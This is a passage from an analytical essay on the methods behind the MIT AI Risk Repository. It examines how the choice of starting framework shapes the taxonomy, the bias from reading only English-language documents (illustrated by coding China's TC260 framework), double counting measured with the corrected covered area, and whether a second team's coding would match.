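They also kept to the authors' exact wording when coding, as they had during extraction. But the coder still has to put each entry in the single most relevant category, and that choice depends on which categories are available. For example, a coder who follows the wording exactly will put "AI-generated disinformation" under malicious use if that category exists and under misinformation if it doesn't.

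Repeated revision is a more convincing defence, because it clearly changed the taxonomy. But the method is much better at revealing missing categories than badly drawn ones, because coders revise mainly when an entry doesn't fit anywhere. An entry that fits badly gives them little reason to reconsider a boundary. The team did sometimes go further, as when it separated dangerous capabilities from conflicting goals after feedback from co-authors.

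Reviewers' attitudes can also affect how much a framework changes. Dixon-Woods warns that people who have invested heavily in a model may unconsciously want to recover that investment, and so neglect evidence that challenges it. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, felt free to depart from the Bolivian model because everyone on the team knew it was only a rough fit. Stokes and colleagues abandoned their first framework, whereas *State-of-the-art technologies for the digital transformation of healthcare services*, a 2026 health review, reports that its starting framework "was refined minimally during synthesis". A framework may barely change because it was already excellent or because the reviewers did not try very hard to change it.

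### What a second run would show

Rebuilding the taxonomy from a different starting framework would directly test how much the result depends on that choice. The Repository's logs can't show this, because each records a single line of revisions from one starting framework. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, one of the included documents, would be a good alternative. It divides its subject into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Coders who started there could easily place conflicting goals and competition between developers, but discrimination and privacy would not fit any of the four categories.

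If different reviewers produced roughly the same subdomains under different headings, that would suggest the subdomains are a stable feature of the literature and the headings are a matter of convention. If the subdomains also differed, users would have reason to doubt any count that depends on them, including the percentage of frameworks that cover a given risk.

Reviewers could measure the similarity with the Rand index, a standard way to compare two classifications of the same items. It considers every pair of entries and asks whether the two taxonomies treat the pair alike:

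$$R = \frac{a + b}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries, $a$ is the number of pairs of entries that share a category in both taxonomies, and $b$ is the number that are in different categories in both. The index doesn't depend on category names, so it works even when two teams have chosen different ones. But it needs a correction for chance. If two people sorted entries at random into seven equal categories, they would still agree on about 76% of pairs, mostly because both would put most pairs in different categories.

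A second run would also need at least one control team that starts from the Weidinger framework again. Different coders might produce different taxonomies even from the same framework, so without a control nobody could tell whether a difference came from the framework or the coders.

In a few weeks, two or three small teams could test how much the taxonomy depends on the starting framework. Each team would take the same random sample of 200 entries and start from a different framework, and then they would compare results. A sample of 200 is probably enough, because the Repository's seven domains were in place after the first 100 entries and most of the subdomains after 200.

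### Reviews that started differently

Hagendorff's review of generative AI ethics is the closest existing comparison. He built his categories from the literature, without a starting framework, and arrived at 378 codes in 19 topics. Some of these topics, such as fairness and privacy, closely match parts of the Repository's taxonomy. This is evidence that those categories do not depend on Weidinger's framework, but only mild evidence, because Hagendorff had also read Weidinger's paper and no one who knows a field can code it without preconceptions.

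Hagendorff has separate topics for education and copyright, while the Repository mentions plagiarism in education under fraud and covers creative work under the devaluation of human effort. This is partly because he reviewed only generative AI and included papers that proposed no classification. His approach also makes it easier for a new subject to get its own heading, because he didn't start with headings it could be placed under. The resulting list is longer and flatter. A company could use the Repository's seven domains to organise a risk report, but it would probably have to group Hagendorff's 19 topics first.

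*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by several of the same people as the Repository, took a middle course. The mitigation team extracted measures from four of its 13 documents and tried sorting them in five ways:

- by stage of risk management
- by stage in an AI system's life
- by who carries out the measure or is affected by it
- by the risk that the measure addresses, as in the Repository's own taxonomy
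- by whether the measure targets the technology or human behaviour

A combination of the second and fifth schemes fit the largest share of the measures, so the team used it as the initial taxonomy. They then modified it three times to fit leftover measures, testing each version on a new document. The four final categories were governance, technical safeguards, operations and transparency.

This seems better than choosing one framework in advance, because the team compared several candidates on real data first. The Repository team could have done the same with Weidinger's taxonomy and three or four others. The four documents should be a random sample, though, since a framework that fits the first few may fit the rest less well.

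Choosing the framework that covers the most entries favors vague categories, because they cover more than precise ones. A category called "other problems" would cover everything. Reviewers who compare starting frameworks this way should therefore also record how often coders hesitated between two categories, and prefer a framework that covers slightly fewer entries if coders find it much easier to apply.

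## What is missed when a review reads only English-language documents?

The AI Risk Repository's two starting frameworks were in English, as were all the entries that coders used to revise them. Slattery and colleagues included only English-language documents to save on retrieval and translation. This rule is common. Uuk and colleagues also used it, and Bandy (2021) screened about 500 articles, all in English, for *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of algorithm audits. Slattery and colleagues state the rule and their reason for it but don't list it as a limitation, even though they want the Repository to help people govern AI across jurisdictions.

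A review has a language bias if it leaves out documents because of their language. It has a country bias if most of its documents come from institutions in a few countries, whatever the language. Fixing one bias doesn't necessarily fix the other. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, one of the Repository's documents, comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary, it focuses on models that work in Chinese and were trained on Chinese text, but it is in English, so it passed the language filter. A team that reads 20 languages could still end up with mostly American and British documents if all its search terms are in English.

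### Where the documents come from

Slattery and colleagues give the country of the first author's institution for the 20 most cited documents in the Repository. Five are American, five British, five Chinese (counting Hong Kong), two Australian, two German and one Turkish. So even with the English-only rule, eight of the 20 come from countries where English isn't the main language. But none comes from Africa, South America or South Asia, and four of the five British documents are from Google DeepMind. Citation counts favour well-known institutions, so the other 54 documents may be more varied.

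Jobin and colleagues accepted AI ethics guidelines in English, French, German, Italian and Greek, but American and British bodies issued 34 of their 84 documents (40%). No African or South American country appears except through international organisations, and neither does China. Only two of the 84 have non-English titles, one in French and one in Italian. The Google searches were all in English, so the search was probably narrower than the language rule allowed.

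The imbalance is greater still in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents maintained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies about 1,000 of these documents by machine in its *AI Governance Map*, warns that most are English-language documents from the US federal government, so the map's patterns don't represent AI governance worldwide. It plans to add more documents from other jurisdictions.

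AGORA includes one important Chinese framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, which AGORA's editors have marked as especially interesting. But according to a note on its entry, the archive doesn't track the issuing authority by name, so someone browsing by authority could easily miss it.

### What medicine and ecology found

Medical researchers have tested whether an English-only rule changes a review's results. They take a meta-analysis that includes trials in several languages, remove the trials that aren't in English, and recalculate the pooled effect.

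Morrison and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of English-language restriction on systematic review-based meta-analyses*, gathered studies that had compared pooled effects with and without non-English research. None had found a major difference, although including the other languages made the estimates more precise. The review limited its conclusion to conventional medicine. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2020), in *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, examined 59 randomly selected Cochrane reviews that had no language limits. They found that the reviews' conclusions stayed the same without the non-English publications, and they consider an English-only rule a reasonable shortcut for reviews that have to be done quickly.

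Ecologists found larger effects from leaving out non-English studies. In *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses*, Konno and colleagues (2020) started from 40 articles by people at Japanese institutions. Only three of the articles had searched in both English and Japanese and found enough studies in each, which gave four meta-analyses to compare. In two of the four, the English and Japanese studies reported significantly different effects, probably because the Japanese studies covered different species and ecosystems. Leaving out the Japanese studies in those two considerably changed the overall average and could reverse its direction. Four meta-analyses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

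Amano and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages for tests of conservation measures. They found 1,234 relevant non-English studies, compared with 4,412 in English. Adding the non-English studies increased the area covered by the evidence by 12–25% and the number of species by 5–32%. These studies tended to have weaker designs, so a reviewer who counted only strong evidence would gain less from them.

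Medicine and ecology probably differ because a blood pressure drug works much the same way in Osaka and Chicago, while the wildlife differs. AI risk resembles medicine in some respects and ecology in others. A model that fails on unusual data will fail in any country, but whether a model threatens people's jobs, votes or government's hold on power depends on where they live.

### Why a small effect on an average proves little about a taxonomy

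The medical results are reassuring about averages. Suppose that the English trials in a meta-analysis have a mean effect $E$, that the other trials have a mean effect $N$, and that the other trials carry a share $w$ of the total weight. Leaving them out changes the pooled effect by

$$E - \left[(1-w)E + wN\right] = w(E - N)$$

If $w$ is 5%, $E$ is 0.40 and $N$ is 0.20, excluding the non-English trials raises the pooled effect only from 0.39 to 0.40, even though the treatment was half as effective in those trials.

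A reviewer who leaves documents out of a taxonomy loses every category that appears only in them. The loss isn't proportional to the share of documents left out, since one document in a hundred can contain a category that the other 99 lack.

Among the Repository's first 43 documents, only a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues covered AI welfare. The Repository later added a second. If Meek's team had published only in Korean, an English-only review would probably have missed their work, and the first version of the taxonomy would have had 22 subdomains instead of 23.

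The 948 later entries needed only one new subdomain, which suggests that the taxonomy was already nearly complete for documents similar to those in the database. A defender of the English-only rule could argue that another 50 entries from Korean or Portuguese documents probably wouldn't add a subdomain either. But almost all of the 948 entries came through the same English-language channels, so they are weak evidence about documents that those channels don't reach.

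The Repository's percentages are shares of all its documents, so a few missing documents would hardly affect them, but a large number would change them. If 20 more Chinese frameworks qualified and all listed threats to social stability, that risk would appear in at least 22% of the documents counted, three times the share for multi-agent risks.

### Coding a Chinese framework

A better way to find what an English-language taxonomy lacks is to try it on a framework from elsewhere. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is a good candidate. TC260 is a Chinese standards committee that works under the country's internet regulator, and it published the framework with an official English text. The framework contains 26 risks, half of which arise from the technology itself and half from its use.

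The Repository team has already included this document and coded it under 15 of the 24 subdomains. The median document covers eight, and only five documents cover more than 15. The published table doesn't show how the team classified each risk, but a coder who applies the Repository's definitions to all 26 risks might get the following results.

Eighteen of the risks clearly belong in one of the Repository's subdomains. For example, adversarial attacks belong under security vulnerabilities, and help with designing biological weapons belongs under cyberattacks and weapons. Even "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing tastes, fit easily, because the Repository describes its information ecosystem subdomain in almost the same words. The other eight risks are harder to place.

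| Risk in the Chinese framework | Nearest subdomains | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Improper content and poisoning in training data | Toxic content; security vulnerabilities | Combines two risks |
| Poor labelling of training data | Lack of robustness; unfair discrimination | One cause with two effects |
| Confusing users and bypassing identity checks | False information; fraud | Combines two risks |
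| Use in crimes such as gambling and drug dealing | Toxic content; fraud | Neither covers ordinary crime well |
| Discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide" between regions | Unfair discrimination; increased inequality | Combines two risks |
| Other countries cutting off chips, software and tools | Competitive dynamics | The harm is a different one |
| Content that threatens "ideological security" | Toxic content | The victim is the state |
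| Changing views on employment, fertility and education | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Covers jobs, but not attitudes or family life |

The first five are ordinary coding problems that occur with frameworks from any country. The last three are more interesting because part of each risk doesn't fit any category.

The supply chain risk is that "certain countries" use export restrictions to disrupt supplies to China's AI industry. Slattery and colleagues coded the document under competitive dynamics, and no other risk in it resembles that subdomain, so they probably put the supply chain risk there. But they define competitive dynamics as developers or states racing ahead and releasing unsafe systems, whereas TC260 describes rivals slowing China's AI development. Someone who looked up China's framework in the Repository could easily conclude that TC260 had warned about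 an AI race.

"Ideological security" appears in a longer entry about harmful content. In Chinese politics, the phrase roughly means protecting the official ideology from rival ideas. The Repository's toxic content subdomain includes inflammatory political speech, but mainly as something that harms the people who see it. The Repository also lists automated censorship as a separate risk, so it classifies as harmful some of what the Chinese government would call a safeguard.

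*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The Repository has no category that fits this risk well, even though Chinese regulators have acted on it more than any other.

The Repository's definition of a risk doesn't specify who has to be harmed, and the team set out to record risks as their authors presented them. By that standard, the team should give a threat to a ruling party's ideology its own label and note who would be harmed. Some readers will think such a threat isn't a risk at all, or is even a benefit, and they could reject it more easily under its own label than under toxic content.

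The third misfit is weaker evidence because the concern about fertility and education is one phrase in a sentence about the "traditional social order", and Sheehan and Singer call the passage brief and ambiguous. It may still be a real gap. People in many countries worry about falling birth rates, and AI companions could plausibly affect them, but the closest the Repository comes is a remark that overreliance on AI can weaken social ties.

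All three risks that fit poorly are political or social. Of the 13 risks that TC260 attributes to the technology itself, all but the supply chain risk fit the Repository reasonably well. We would expect this pattern if excluding non-English documents affects reviews of technical risks as it does reviews in medicine, and reviews of social risks as it does reviews in ecology. But a second coder would place some entries differently, and one Chinese framework can't represent documents from Brazil or Kenya.

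These misfits arose in the synthesis, when coders had to choose from categories that came mostly from American and British documents. The language filter didn't cause them, since the framework was in English and the team had included it. The misfits also weaken the argument that the taxonomy is nearly complete. The Chinese entries were among the 948 later ones, and although three of them fit badly, they led to no new subdomain. The team may have added so few subdomains partly because its coders accepted the nearest existing one.

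The Repository also lacks version 2.0 of the framework, which TC260 released in September 2025, again with an English translation. The Repository's list of documents runs to December 2025 but contains only the 2024 version. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, describes a new category of wider effects that includes job replacement and pressure on energy and resources. Sheehan and Singer add that the new edition covers emotional dependence on AI systems. Coding this edition would add at least two subdomains, environmental harm and overreliance, to the 15 in the Repository's record of the Chinese framework. Since the text was available in English, it is more likely that nobody recommended it or that the team doesn't routinely check for new editions.

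### What broader reviews added

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) shows how a taxonomy can include Chinese concerns. Its taxonomy, AIR 2024, draws on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 company policies from around the world. It has four levels, with 314 specific risks at the lowest. One higher-level category, "disrupting social order", comes largely from Chinese rules. A coder could put ideological security there rather than misclassify it as a harm to individual users.

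AIR 2024 could include "disrupting social order" as a category partly because its authors chose their sources by jurisdiction. They compared what governments and companies had restricted, so Chinese rules counted as evidence alongside EU ones. The taxonomy is also much finer than the Repository's, which makes it easier to keep unusual items separate. The Repository includes a 2024 document by Zeng that is probably AIR 2024, and its coders found 11 of the Repository's 24 subdomains in it. None of the 24 corresponds to "disrupting social order", so coding the document this way would lose the distinction again.

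*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. It identified 17 principles, compared with 11 in Jobin's review, and the new ones included labour rights and the rights of children. The difference cannot all be attributed to the extra languages, because the sample was also more than twice as large, the documents were newer and Corrêa's team divided up the principles differently.

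The review did much less to reduce country bias. About two-thirds of the 200 documents came from North America and Western Europe, and only one came from Africa. Adding Spanish and Portuguese lets reviewers include Latin American guidelines, but only if those guidelines exist and reviewers can find them. Some of the imbalance reflects who publishes on AI ethics, which reviewers can't correct by searching harder.

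### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to run the existing search without the language filter and report how many records this adds in each language. Scopus indexes many papers in other languages with English titles and abstracts, so an English search string can find them. The Repository team applied the filter inside its Scopus query and so never saw the records it removed. Counting them would take minutes and show readers roughly how large the problem is, at least for academic papers.

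A review that reads only English-language documents would miss ones like CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI safety governance from a government research institute. Its preface refers to the institute's earlier work, including a 2022 AI safety framework and a 2024 report on governing AI risks. None of these is on the Repository's list, but any of them might qualify, and someone who reads Chinese could probably check in an afternoon.

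Finding such documents systematically requires searches in other languages, and reviewers can't simply translate their search terms. The title of the CAICT report uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and has no word for risk, harm or hazard, so a Chinese version of the Repository's search string would not match it. A native speaker who knows the subject has to choose the terms. Reviewers would also need to search national databases for journal articles and the websites of ministries and institutes for reports.

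Screening non-English papers would be slow, though perhaps no less productive than screening English ones. Amano and colleagues found one relevant study in every 340 non-English papers they screened, close to the Repository's rate of one in 400. The screening software would help less at first, because a word-based model like the Repository's first one couldn't use what it learned from English abstracts to rank Chinese ones. A team would have to label new records in each language, translate the abstracts, or use a model that handles several languages.

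With little effort, the review team could ask experts from other regions to name the main frameworks in their countries, provided that it looks beyond people who already publish in English.

Translation is now the easiest part to pay for, because language models can translate a long report for very little, but mistakes are still a concern. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, compared AI rules in four jurisdictions and warned that translations of Chinese policy can lose legal and cultural meaning. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The Repository puts these in different domains, so the translator's choice could decide where a risk is coded.

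A bilingual reader should check the name and definition of every risk, along with a random sample of the remaining text. For a framework the size of TC260's, this means checking 26 short entries. The database should also keep the original wording next to the translation.

Reviewers can test a machine translation before relying on it. Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework contains the Chinese and official English texts in one file. A team could translate the Chinese text by machine, have one person code that translation and another code the official English, and compare the results. A third person would also have to code the official English so that the team could distinguish translation errors from ordinary disagreement between coders.

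Specialist translations are usually more reliable than machine translations, and some are free. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* is an English version of a Chinese national standard, with a note on how it differs from an earlier draft, which CSET also translated. But translators choose what to translate, so a review that relied on CSET would include a useful but unrepresentative selection of Chinese documents, those that interest policy researchers in Washington.

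No small team can do all this for every language, but a pilot in one language would be affordable. Twenty Chinese frameworks with about 25 risks each would give about 500 entries, less than a third of what the Repository already holds, and one or two bilingual coders could work through them. The coders should be able to record that an entry fits nowhere well, instead of having to pick the nearest subdomain. Finding no new categories would give the team evidence for leaving Chinese documents out, while finding several would show that the taxonomy had missed categories of risk by excluding them.

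## How often is the same risk counted more than once?

Adding 20 Chinese frameworks to the AI Risk Repository would bring in some new risks and many it already includes. Most broad lists of AI risks mention discrimination and loss of privacy, so each new list largely repeats earlier ones. This repetition, which reviewers call overlap, does little harm in a checklist but can make counts and percentages very misleading.

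### Double counting in medicine

Medical reviewers run into overlap when they write an overview, which is a review of systematic reviews. Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021), in *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, mention a team that found 57 meta-analyses of the same group of blood thinners for preventing strokes. Reviews of one question tend to include many of the same trials, so anyone who pools their results counts the same patients repeatedly. Patients are also counted repeatedly, on a smaller scale, when one trial produces three articles and a reviewer enters each as a separate study.

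A meta-analysis treats each result as new information. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* explains that including a trial more than once therefore narrows the confidence interval, even though the evidence is no stronger. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, entering every trial twice makes the interval 29% narrower ($1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$).

Repetition can also change the estimate. Suppose two equally precise trials found improvements of 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. If three reviews include the first trial and only one includes the second, counting every appearance separately gives 0.5. Lunny and colleagues say overlap affects precision and does not cause bias, presumably because the repeated trials could just as easily be the ones with small effects. But trials with striking results are more likely to become famous, and reviewers may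 find famous trials more easily.

A count of AI risks has no confidence interval, but repetition still gives readers false confidence. A risk that appears in 30 frameworks seems better established than one that appears in three, even if all 30 took it from the same paper.

### How repeats get into a risk database

Most repeats arise because different teams name the same risk. By the percentages that Slattery and colleagues published, about 75 of the Repository's entries, from about 40 documents, concern loss of privacy. These repeats help show how many frameworks cover privacy, and they are a problem only if someone counts them as 75 separate risks.

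Some teams publish the same framework more than once. The Repository includes taxonomies that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, 2022 and 2023 (the 2022 one was the starting framework for the taxonomy of harms). The 2021 and 2022 taxonomies cover the same 13 of the Repository's 24 subdomains, and the 2023 taxonomy covers those and two more. Two reports led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, from 2024 and 2025, cover 11 subdomains each and have ten in common.

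Repeats also occur within a single document, because the Repository counts both categories and subcategories as entries. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy has six areas and 20 subcategories, so it could supply 26 entries, though the six areas are mostly headings for the subcategories. A framework with more levels of headings gets more entries without describing more risks.

Repeats are hardest to spot when they come from a shared source. The Repository includes several literature reviews and surveys that took many of their risks from earlier documents. For example, it contains Hagendorff's review of generative AI ethics and at least seven of the works he cites, including those by Weidinger, Shelby and Solaiman. If all eight documents list the same risk, the mention in Hagendorff's review isn't independent of the other seven.

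The Repository may even start counting its own categories as additional risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* describes a 2025 framework by Eisenberg and colleagues that links one of its safety measures to the risk "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is the exact name of a Repository subdomain. When people who use the Repository's categories publish their own lists of risks, and those lists are added to the database, the Repository's wording will come back as new entries.

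### What the number 1,725 means

Slattery and colleagues refer to "1,725 distinct risks" in one passage of their paper. The Repository's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, advertises more than 1,700 risks. VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* described the first version as a database of "more than 700 unique risks". All of these numbers are counts of entries. Elsewhere in the paper, Slattery and colleagues describe the 1,725 items more exactly, as "risk categories" or "sub-categories".

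The team kept equivalent entries separate to stay faithful to its sources, which is a good policy for a database. If the team had merged two entries that differ in some small but important way, users couldn't recover the difference. With separate entries, anyone who disagrees with the team's taxonomy can regroup the originals.

A company that used all 1,725 entries as a checklist would assess the same privacy problem dozens of times. Journalists and policymakers may mistakenly conclude that researchers have identified well over a thousand separate risks.

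The number of different risks depends on how finely they are divided, but it is probably in the hundreds at most. Hagendorff combined similar codes as he went and ended with 378 from 179 documents, more than twice as many documents as the Repository has. His subject was narrower, but he also recorded recommendations and benefits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* has only 70 subcategories.

### The corrected covered area

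Reviewers in medicine often measure overlap with the corrected covered area (CCA), which Pieper and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity*, an overview of dental research, describes how it works. Reviewers draw up a table with a row for each study and a column for each review, and mark which reviews include which studies. Then they calculate

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N - r}{rc - r}$$

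where $N$ is the number of marks, $r$ the number of different studies and $c$ the number of reviews. The top of the fraction is the number of repeats, since it leaves out each study's first appearance. The bottom is the largest number of repeats possible, which would occur if every review included every study. By convention, a CCA of up to 5% is slight overlap, 6–10% is moderate, 11–15% is high, and anything above 15% is very high.

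Reviewers can adapt this to AI risks by using risks as the rows and frameworks as the columns. The invented example below has four frameworks, ten different risks and 22 mentions.

| Risk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | X | X | X | X |
| Loss of privacy | X | X | X | X |
| False information | X | X | X | |
| Cyberattacks | X | X | | X |
| Job losses | X | X | | |
| Energy use | X | X | | |
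| Overreliance on AI | | | X | |
| Security flaws | | | X | |
| Races between developers | | | | X |
| AI welfare | | | | X |

The CCA is $(22 - 10)/(40 - 10)$, or 40%. The usual medical thresholds, which would class this as very high, make little sense here. Two medical reviews that share a trial contain the same data, but two teams that both list discrimination may have identified it independently, which would be a reason to take it more seriously.

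The CCA can't show whether frameworks identified the same risks independently. Frameworks A and B list the same six risks, perhaps because B is a new edition of A, or perhaps because two teams that had never heard of each other chose the same ones. The CCA is 40% either way, because the formula uses only three totals. A reviewer who knew that B was a new edition could combine the two columns, which would lower the CCA to 30%.

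### Overlap in the Repository

Slattery and colleagues published a table of which documents cover which subdomains, so readers can calculate the Repository's CCA. The 72 documents with usable entries have 607 marks across 24 subdomains, which gives a CCA of 34%. This means little more than that an average document covers about a third of the subdomains.

The figure also depends heavily on the choice of rows. With the seven broad domains as rows, the same documents have a CCA of about two-thirds. If each of the 1,725 entries counted as a different risk, the CCA would be zero. Readers can therefore interpret a CCA for risk frameworks only if the reviewer also reports how they decided which entries describe the same risk.

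Corrected covered area (CCA) is more useful for small groups of documents, because an average over a whole collection can hide heavy overlap within them. For example, *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma*, an overview of six reviews, had a moderate overall CCA of 8.8%, yet one of the reviews shared 16 of its 17 studies with another.

For two documents, the CCA is simply the number of risks they share divided by the number of different risks in either.

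| Documents | Subdomains covered by at least one | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 24 | 34% |
| Weidinger's three taxonomies | 15 | 87% |
| Bengio's two reports | 12 | 83% |
| Weidinger (2022) and NIST (2024) | 14 | 64% |

The last pair comes from separate organisations. NIST is the US government's standards agency, and Weidinger works at Google DeepMind. Their 64% overlap could mean that two groups of experts independently noticed the same problems, or that NIST's staff had read Weidinger. A high CCA is a good reason to look for copying but isn't evidence of it, so a reviewer would have to check NIST's reference list to find out.

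### Tracing a claim to its source

Hagendorff traced the citations behind a few claims. One, repeated in many publications, was that language models could help people create pathogens. The citations led to only a handful of experiments, which in his view didn't show that a language model would help someone do this more than an ordinary search engine would. He concluded that much of the literature repeats earlier publications, and that some risks become popular topics without much evidence.

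He made a similar complaint about the claim that language models leak personal information, because the research he cites found them bad at linking such information to particular people. This objection is weaker, since "leak" covers several problems. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* includes published test results for an early version of GPT-4 that had been given email addresses during a conversation. The model never revealed them when asked directly, but did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% after three. A model that is bad at linking information to people can therefore still reveal what it was given in a conversation, and a count that puts both problems under "privacy" hides the difference.

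The evidence on pathogens has also changed since Hagendorff wrote. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, after testing it, the company could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies took the danger much more seriously than Hagendorff's account of the evidence would suggest, though neither claimed to have proved it.

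Hagendorff may have been right that the claim had little support in early 2024, but the people who repeated it may still have been right to worry. A count of frameworks could not have settled the question. Even a document that doubts the claim can raise the count. The Repository's coders placed part of Hagendorff's taxonomy in the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, so his review adds one to the number of documents that cover that subdomain.

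### How long lists dominate a count

Counting entries gives the most influence to the document with the longest list. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collects 831 measures against AI risk from 13 documents. NIST's profile for generative AI supplied 203 of them and a British government paper supplied 170, which together make up 45% of the total. A Californian bill supplied ten. If NIST's staff had split each of their measures in two, without adding any new ideas, their share would have risen from 24% to 39%.

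Repeated entries affect which measures look popular. Data governance and whistleblower protection each appear in seven of the 13 documents, but data governance has 57 entries and whistleblower protection has ten. A reader who counts entries could conclude that data governance gets almost six times as much support.

The Repository has the same problem. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, nine frameworks added about 600 entries in April 2025, while another nine added only about 200 that December. The Initiative's rounded figures for all four versions add up to somewhat more than the actual total of 1,725, but the nine April frameworks clearly supplied around a third of all entries, despite making up only an eighth of the documents.

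### Percentages of entries and percentages of documents

For each subdomain, Slattery and colleagues report its share of the entries they could classify and the share of documents that mention it at least once.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% |
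| Security of AI systems | 7% | 34% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |

Toxic content is tied for the largest share of entries among the 24 subdomains, but about half of the subdomains appear in a larger share of documents. Documents that mention toxic content have about five entries on it each, compared with about two for discrimination. Toxic content is easy to divide into categories such as hate speech, violence and pornography, which probably explains most of the difference.

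Multi-agent risks also have about three times as many entries as competitive dynamics, but competitive dynamics appear in three times as many documents. Many of the multi-agent entries may come from one paper, by Hammond and colleagues, that is entirely about multi-agent risks.

The share of documents is usually the better figure to quote. It measures what proportion of frameworks mention a risk, which is something people want to know, and splitting a category into ten doesn't change it. The share of entries roughly measures how much detail the authors went into, and it can badly mislead someone who takes it for a measure of attention. Misinformation, for example, accounts for only 5% of entries, but 47% of documents cover it.

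When risks are measured by the percentage of documents that mention them, a framework that mentions a risk in half a sentence counts as much as one with a chapter on it. Percentages for the seven broad domains also depend on how many subdomains each contains, because a document needs to match only one subdomain to count towards the domain. The domain for AI system safety has six subdomains and appears in 78% of documents. Misinformation has two, so a document has fewer ways to match it.

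### Correcting for repetition

The most direct remedy is to merge equivalent entries. Reviewers can do this without losing anything if they keep the original entries and add a shared identifier to those that describe the same risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* does this for leaks of personal information, linking one identifier to seven outside frameworks. It records four as exact matches, two as close, and one, an article of the EU's AI Act, as narrower. With such identifiers, the Repository could report both the number of entries and the number of different risks. Someone would have to judge all 1,725 entries, though, and another team would probably merge them somewhat differently.

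Grouping related frameworks takes much less work. Medical reviewers often choose one review from several on the same question, but this can leave out data. Lunny and colleagues imagine three reviews that cover 12 trials between them. The largest review leaves out the four newest trials, and the best and the most recent each leave out six. Reviewers of risk frameworks can avoid this loss by treating each family of related frameworks as one document that covers everything any of its members covers. Weidinger's family would then count once, with 15 subdomains.

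Reviewers still have to decide which documents belong to the same family. Iason Gabriel and Nahema Marchal both co-wrote Weidinger's 2023 paper, and each also led another document in the Repository. A sensible rule would be to group documents only when a team revises its own earlier list, since people who have worked together can still have different ideas. Grouping documents by overlap alone would work badly. Lunny and colleagues describe a medical rule that drops the smaller of two reviews if they have at least 25% of their research in common. Applied to subdomains, this rule would remove NIST's profile because it resembles Weidinger's taxonomy.

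Counting documents instead of entries removes the effect of long lists and of headings counted alongside their subcategories. But it still counts a family of three documents as three, and it can't show whether documents share a source.

To find out whether frameworks rely on the same evidence for a risk, reviewers have to map citations, as Hagendorff did. They could build the same kind of table as for the corrected covered area (CCA), with original experiments or incidents as the rows. They could then report, for example, that ten frameworks mention a risk but cite only three experiments between them. This would take far too long for every risk, but it is worth doing for the few claims that a regulator is likely to act on, especially if they sound alarming and the frameworks mostly cite one another.

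Finally, reviewers can test how much a family matters by repeating the analysis without it or counting it only once. Weidinger's team has the most influence on the subdomain of unequal performance across groups, meaning that an AI system works worse for some people than for others. Her team wrote three of the 12 documents that cover it. Counting the three as one lowers the subdomain's share from 12 of 72 documents (17%) to 10 of 70 (14%). (The published figure is 16%, perhaps because of a slightly different denominator.) For toxic content, the share falls from 33% to 31%.

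These are small changes, so Weidinger's repeated publications don't seriously distort the Repository's percentages of documents. Her influence on other authors could matter more, but this test can't detect it.

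## Would a second team extract and code the same risks?

Counting Weidinger's three taxonomies as one barely changes the AI Risk Repository's percentages. But the percentages also depend on how the team decided what to copy from the documents and which category to give each entry. If another team with the same instructions would have built a very different database, the percentages partly reflect the first team's habits.

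Two teams can differ in three judgements:

- which documents to include
- where one risk ends and the next begins in a text
- which category each risk belongs in

Moderate differences between two teams compound over the steps of a review. Suppose another team included 80% of the Repository's documents, drew the same boundaries around 75% of the risks in them, and gave 75% of those risks the same category. If these differences were independent, the team would reproduce only 45% of the entries (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75). These percentages are invented, because nobody has repeated the review.

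### What the Repository team checked

| Step | Who did it | Check by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Screening database records | Two people | They agreed on 21 of 23 trial records |
| Reading 91 full texts | One person | Another person read 10% and agreed every time |
| Extracting risks | Individuals, after calibration | No agreement figure |
| Coding risks | One reviewer per entry, from a group of three | Discussion of some entries, but no agreement figure |

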